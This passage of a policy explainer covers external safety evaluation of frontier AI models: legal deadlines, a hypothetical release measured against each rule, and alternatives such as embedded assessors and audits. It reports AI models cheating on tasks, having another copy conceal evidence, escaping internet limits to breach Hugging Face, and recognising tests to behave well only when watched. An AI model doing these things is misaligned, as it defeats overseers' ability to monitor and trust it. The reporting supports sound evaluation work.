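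The minister's main argument soon weakened when the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1 before launch. Parliament also can't easily check how well the voluntary system works. In January an MP had asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters, for commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

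Compulsion also has drawbacks. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. If British testers could block a release, companies might send them only the required model and stop volunteering the extra information that makes tests more useful. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a separate regulator, which would reduce that problem but not remove it, since companies would know that serious findings went to the regulator. An American developer could also decide to launch later in Britain, or the US government could forbid it to share a model at all, as the Fable 5 directive showed.

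A law would also have to define what the institute tests. The same model can be far more dangerous as an agent with tools and internet access than when it only answers questions. In July the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs of agents with internet access. The tests ran without the developers' filters against hacking, so those figures don't show how the public versions would behave. A right to see "the model" before release might cover only the public version, and the institute would then lose its chance to study other versions.

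### One invented release under every rule

Suppose a large Californian developer opens a free public preview of a new model, Plover, in the United States and Europe on 1 February 2027. The developer used more than 10^26 operations to train Plover and finished its own tests in January, but gave no outsider access before the release. It publishes nothing until 22 February, 21 days later, when it releases a system card and sends the same document to the AI Office as its Model Report. The company has signed the EU Code and every voluntary agreement described above.

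| Rule | Does the release breach it? | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes, because no outsider tested Plover first. The late card alone breaks no deadline | Criticism |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Probably not. The company assessed the risks before deploying Plover | Criticism |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for the late report, unless the extension applies, and for the lack of outside evaluation, unless an exception applies | Fine under the AI Act, or an order to restrict or withdraw Plover |
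| California's SB 53 | Yes. The report was due on day 0 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes. The report was due on day 0 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No. The government preview is voluntary | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Not by releasing first. The accord does not link audits to releases | None |
| UK | No. No law requires testing or a report before release | None |

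Under the EU extension, the report would arrive on the last permitted day, because day 21 is the fifteenth business day after the launch. This assumes that the company had sent an interim report on day 0 and that the AI Office accepted that it was acting in good faith. The company could also have met the EU deadline by sending the full report privately on day 0, while the public waited three weeks to see it.

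In the United States, the company could probably have satisfied both states' laws by publishing a short document on 1 February that summarised its risk assessments and their results and stated that no outside evaluator had taken part. It could still have published the full card on day 21. These laws prevent a developer from publishing nothing at launch, but they do much less to stop it from publishing a thin report first and the useful details later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

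If the company had still been testing on 1 February, the result in California would depend on its own framework. If it had promised there to finish those tests before deployment, the launch would be a second violation. Otherwise, it could summarise the tests it had completed and launch. In the EU, the launch would breach the Code whatever the company had promised, because signatories must finish their risk assessment before a model goes on the market.

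### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine or other penalty for a late or missing safety report. The closest thing to a case is the Midas Project's argument that SpaceXAI may have broken SB 53 by launching Grok 4.5 six days before its model card. This remains an allegation, and the Attorney General would have to take it to court.

The argument looks plausible given the published dates. SB 53 had been in force for six months, and Cursor's customers were third parties using the model. SpaceXAI could answer that it had met the requirement in another document, or that Grok 4.5 was not a new frontier model under the law's definition. The second answer would depend partly on how much computing power went into training, which outsiders can only estimate.

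Grok 4.20 may be a clearer example, although it has attracted less attention. If the date usually given for its public beta is right, xAI published the model card seven weeks after the law required a report. An earlier document could change this conclusion.

In Europe, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and it could not yet fine anyone when either model came out. Breaches there will also be harder for outsiders to notice, because companies send Model Reports to the AI Office privately. Anyone can see that a company's website has no system card, but the public may never learn that a Model Report was late.

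## Should safety evaluation be tied to release at all?

The laws in California, New York and the EU all require a safety report by the release date. Several outside evaluators argue that testing just before release is the wrong time, because a model can do harm inside the company months before launch and some failures appear only during long use. They want outsiders to examine models and their developers at other times as well.

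### The case against relying on a pre-launch test

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough:

- Some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment. A misaligned model might set up agents that run inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.
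- Many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator who has only the model can't see whether the company monitors all its internal uses, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.
- Models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them.

Apollo's main example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access and compromised Hugging Face's live systems. An evaluator who arrives a week before launch can't prevent something that happened earlier in development. But the incident doesn't show that pre-launch tests are a poor way to decide whether a model should be released to the public.

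Tests before release may be too short to show how a model behaves over long use. When OpenAI gave some of its staff a model built for long tasks, it found that the model often kept trying where earlier ones had stopped and gone back to the user. Each step could look acceptable while the steps together led to something nobody would have approved. Such a model may work on one task for days or weeks. Most evaluators have had less than three weeks before a release, so they could watch few such runs from start to finish and would have little time to act on what they saw.

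A serious finding is also much harder to act on in the last week before launch than it would have been two months earlier. So close to launch, the developer has to choose between fixing the model and keeping to its schedule.

### Why release still matters

The main reply is that release is a developer's last chance to withhold a model from everyone outside the company. OpenAI could easily pause its long-running model because only a limited number of its own staff were using it.

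Developers can't withdraw a model's weights once they have published them, so before publishing they have to find even the failures that take weeks of use to appear. Offering the model as a hosted service first gives people some time to look for such failures, as Moonshot did for 11 days with Kimi K3.

Release also changes who can misuse the model. Inside the company, the users are employees whom the developer can identify. After a public release, the users include criminals, and the safeguards against them are often not final until shortly before launch. Throughout training, evaluators can study whether a model deceives its developer, but they can't test the filters meant to prevent public misuse until the developer has built them.

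A launch also gives outsiders some leverage, because the developer wants to sell the model and a law can set conditions on selling it. If evaluation followed only a quarterly schedule, a developer could launch a model the day after one assessment and have it in use for three months before the next. Tests tied to a planned launch can change the outcome, as when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

These replies support keeping a check at release, particularly for misuse and for open weights. They don't support leaving all outside scrutiny until then.

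### What more time would not fix

A longer access window would help with some of the problems of a late test, but not with a model that recognises the test. Apollo Research had this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6, and its *All Governances Papers* calls this ability evaluation awareness.

Repeating a test may not help if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 runs that it does not recognise as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in about 1 of every 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing none in 300 runs is then 74%, compared with 5% if the model recognised no tests. Running the test about 3,000 times would bring that chance back down to 5%, but if the model recognises every test, no number of runs will be enough.

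Evaluators therefore try to make tests more realistic and to measure whether models notice they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It looked for signs that the models would sabotage safety research, and separately examined how well they could tell a test from real use. Evaluators need both measurements, because good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence if the model knows it is in one.

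Cheating causes a different problem, because the evaluator sees what the model did but has to decide how to score it. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on that decision. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating did not solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

Running the same tasks more times would have made each estimate more precise, but evaluators still wouldn't have known which one to use. Having time to rewrite the tasks could have helped more, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats. But a newer model may find loopholes in the rewritten tasks too.

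GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and reported the incidents, which METR took as a good sign about the company's monitoring. In some of these incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR believes evaluators could not check this in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Some of the alternatives to pre-launch testing are meant to provide that access.

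### Assessments on a calendar

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of company-wide assessments that were not tied to any launch. The trial covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote a single public report. It tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026.

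The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. In this respect the terms were better than those METR had a few months later for GPT-5.6 Sol, when METR's post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

The companies still had a lot of influence over the calendar-based assessment. Until a company approved some of its information for publication, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies, and one reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the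 company needs the evaluation. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

This kind of assessment would have done little about late system cards. METR published its report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. At that pace, results from an assessment that ended on the day Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro would have come out six weeks after Google's first model card. xAI did not participate, so the exercise would not have covered Grok models. The advantage of such an assessment is that it can examine models that are never released to the public, which would not get a card at launch.

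### Outside testing during training

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, not only before launch. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access, though it was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI. Ten days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish.

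In this approach, evaluators test a series of checkpoints to find when a behaviour appears, which may let them link it to a change in the training. Some evaluators already do a limited version of this. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a comparison with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models.

Testing during training could have answered the main question about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was whether Google had finished its tests or was withholding the results. An outside group that had followed the training would have had dated records of its tests, but it could have told the public only if its contract allowed that. Early results need a final check before release, because more training can change the model.

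In its principles for outside assessments, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is normal for security flaws, because publishing one before it is fixed could help attackers. It is less suitable for a finding that a model deceives its users, especially if the model is about to go on sale. If the time allowed for fixes runs past the launch, people may start using the model without knowing about the problem.

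### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its own offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the inspectors who work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An embedded assessor can ask the engineer who ran a test about an unexpected result, and the company doesn't have to send sensitive material outside.

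The first trial took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

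Dario Amodei then committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators permanently, and Altman followed. Constantin reports that in September, Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks and terms differ:

- Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the team as six people, who will spend four months on the work.
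- METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It will have access to checkpoints and monitoring records, and may find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks from early December.
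- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what it learns.

The published terms give Apollo more freedom than an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, but they still restrict what it can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the missing confirmation limits its conclusions.

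Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and outsiders have no other way to study those models. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive all the findings, including any that aren't public.

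Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. By early December Apollo was also complaining publicly. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at the group Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. OpenAI called Apollo's account a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. The full agreement would help settle the dispute, but outsiders have already learned of it while the work is under way because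 Apollo has the right to describe the limits on its work publicly.

Money is another difficulty. Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, according to Constantin, and Accenture is also a major customer for Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from a shared fund or a government, but that neither exists yet. Transluce has avoided part of this problem by accepting no payment from OpenAI, which covers only costs such as computing, equipment and workspace.

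Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that many questions remained about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Paying evaluators from another source would address only their independence. An independent evaluator working on site may still have tests that the model recognises. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a similar concern about how to ensure that evaluators' new access produces useful results.

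Embedded assessors could know a great deal and still be unable to tell the public in time. When xAI opened the beta of Grok 4.20, an assessor inside the company could have checked whether its filters for dangerous biology were in place. But Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least once a quarter, and on a quarterly schedule the public might have waited longer than the 49 days xAI apparently took to publish its card. Embedded assessors would have needed the right to issue a short statement on launch day, saying which version the company had tested and which tests were still running.

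### Audits of the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more formal system based partly on financial auditing. Auditors would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. An audit could use embedding to give evaluators access.

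The proposal has four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best that current practice achieves, and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's word and assesses risks across the company. This is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
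- At levels 3 and 4, the auditor takes progressively less on trust. At level 4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Audits would continue whether or not a developer was releasing a model. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, periodically, monitor some systems automatically, and carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. They would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. A developer could not rely on a favourable report about its last model if the new one was very different.

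In the Gemini case, an auditor could have checked Google's statement of 2 April 2025 that it had finished its internal tests before release. At level 1, the auditor would probably have relied on records that Google selected. At level 2, the auditor could have looked at other evidence and compared the dates with Google's own rules. What the public learned would still have depended on when the auditor reported and how much the report disclosed. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, but would allow summaries or redacted versions for the public.

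The paper warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and that the industry needs many more auditors without a drop in quality. To protect auditors' independence, it proposes that they disclose their financial ties and that a separate body supervise them. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, though their experience also makes them well placed to design it.

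Some auditing is becoming compulsory. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with its safety rules. A yearly audit might reveal that a developer habitually publishes reports late, but it would not make the developer publish a particular report on launch day.

### Public testing on launch day

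After the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, two researchers proposed a small team to test new models on launch day. The team would have to do most of its work beforehand. It would choose a few tests, run them on older models for comparison, set up its software and accounts, and reserve money for computing. When a new model came out, the team would connect it, run the tests, check whether any failures were refusals or technical faults, and publish the scores with the exact version and date.

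The approach would have been quite useful where model cards came long after release. A team that needed a week could have published results on Gemini 2.5 Pro 15 days before Google's first model card, and on Grok 4.20 about six weeks before xAI's card, if the usual date for the beta is right. For Grok 4.5, the team would have published a day after the card came out.

A team that starts testing on launch day controls what it publishes, within the developer's terms of use. Its results are limited evidence of safety, because it faces the same filters as any customer and has no time to investigate subtle behaviour. It also can't find out whether the developer tested the model before release. The team starts too late to prevent the launch, though with a model like Kimi K3, it could still get a quick result from the hosted version before the developer publishes the weights.

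### How the alternatives compare

| Approach | Timing | Access | Right to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test before launch | Usually days to three weeks before release | The model, sometimes without safeguards | Depends on the contract; OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol | None; the developer decides |
| METR's periodic assessment | Set dates, unrelated to launches | Top internal models, their reasoning and non-public information | METR controls the public report; companies control their non-public information and could withdraw silently | None |
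| Outside testing during training | While the developer is still changing the model | Checkpoints, and possibly training records | OpenAI set no terms when it announced the plan | None announced |
| Embedded assessors | A fixed period or continuous | Internal systems, staff and documents, within agreed limits | Assessors write the reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information | None, but Transluce can take concerns to a board committee |
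| Frontier AI audit (proposed) | Periodic, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents | Deep access that increases with the level of assurance | Summary or redacted version for the public; full report for the board | None unless a law or regulator adds it |
| Launch-day team | From the first hours of public access | The public product, or the weights if published | The team decides, within the terms of use | None |

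None of these arrangements lets an outsider stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee responsible for responding to each report. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board and, in the worst cases, to a government body. The company would also publish which recommendations it intends to follow.

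A developer could go further and promise not to release a model while an outside assessor's serious finding remains unresolved, regardless of when the assessor reported it. The developer would then have a reason to invite assessors early, since a late finding would be more likely to delay the launch. The promise would need an agreed definition of "serious" and someone other than the developer to decide when the problem was fixed. For an open-weight model, that decision would have to come before the developer published the weights.
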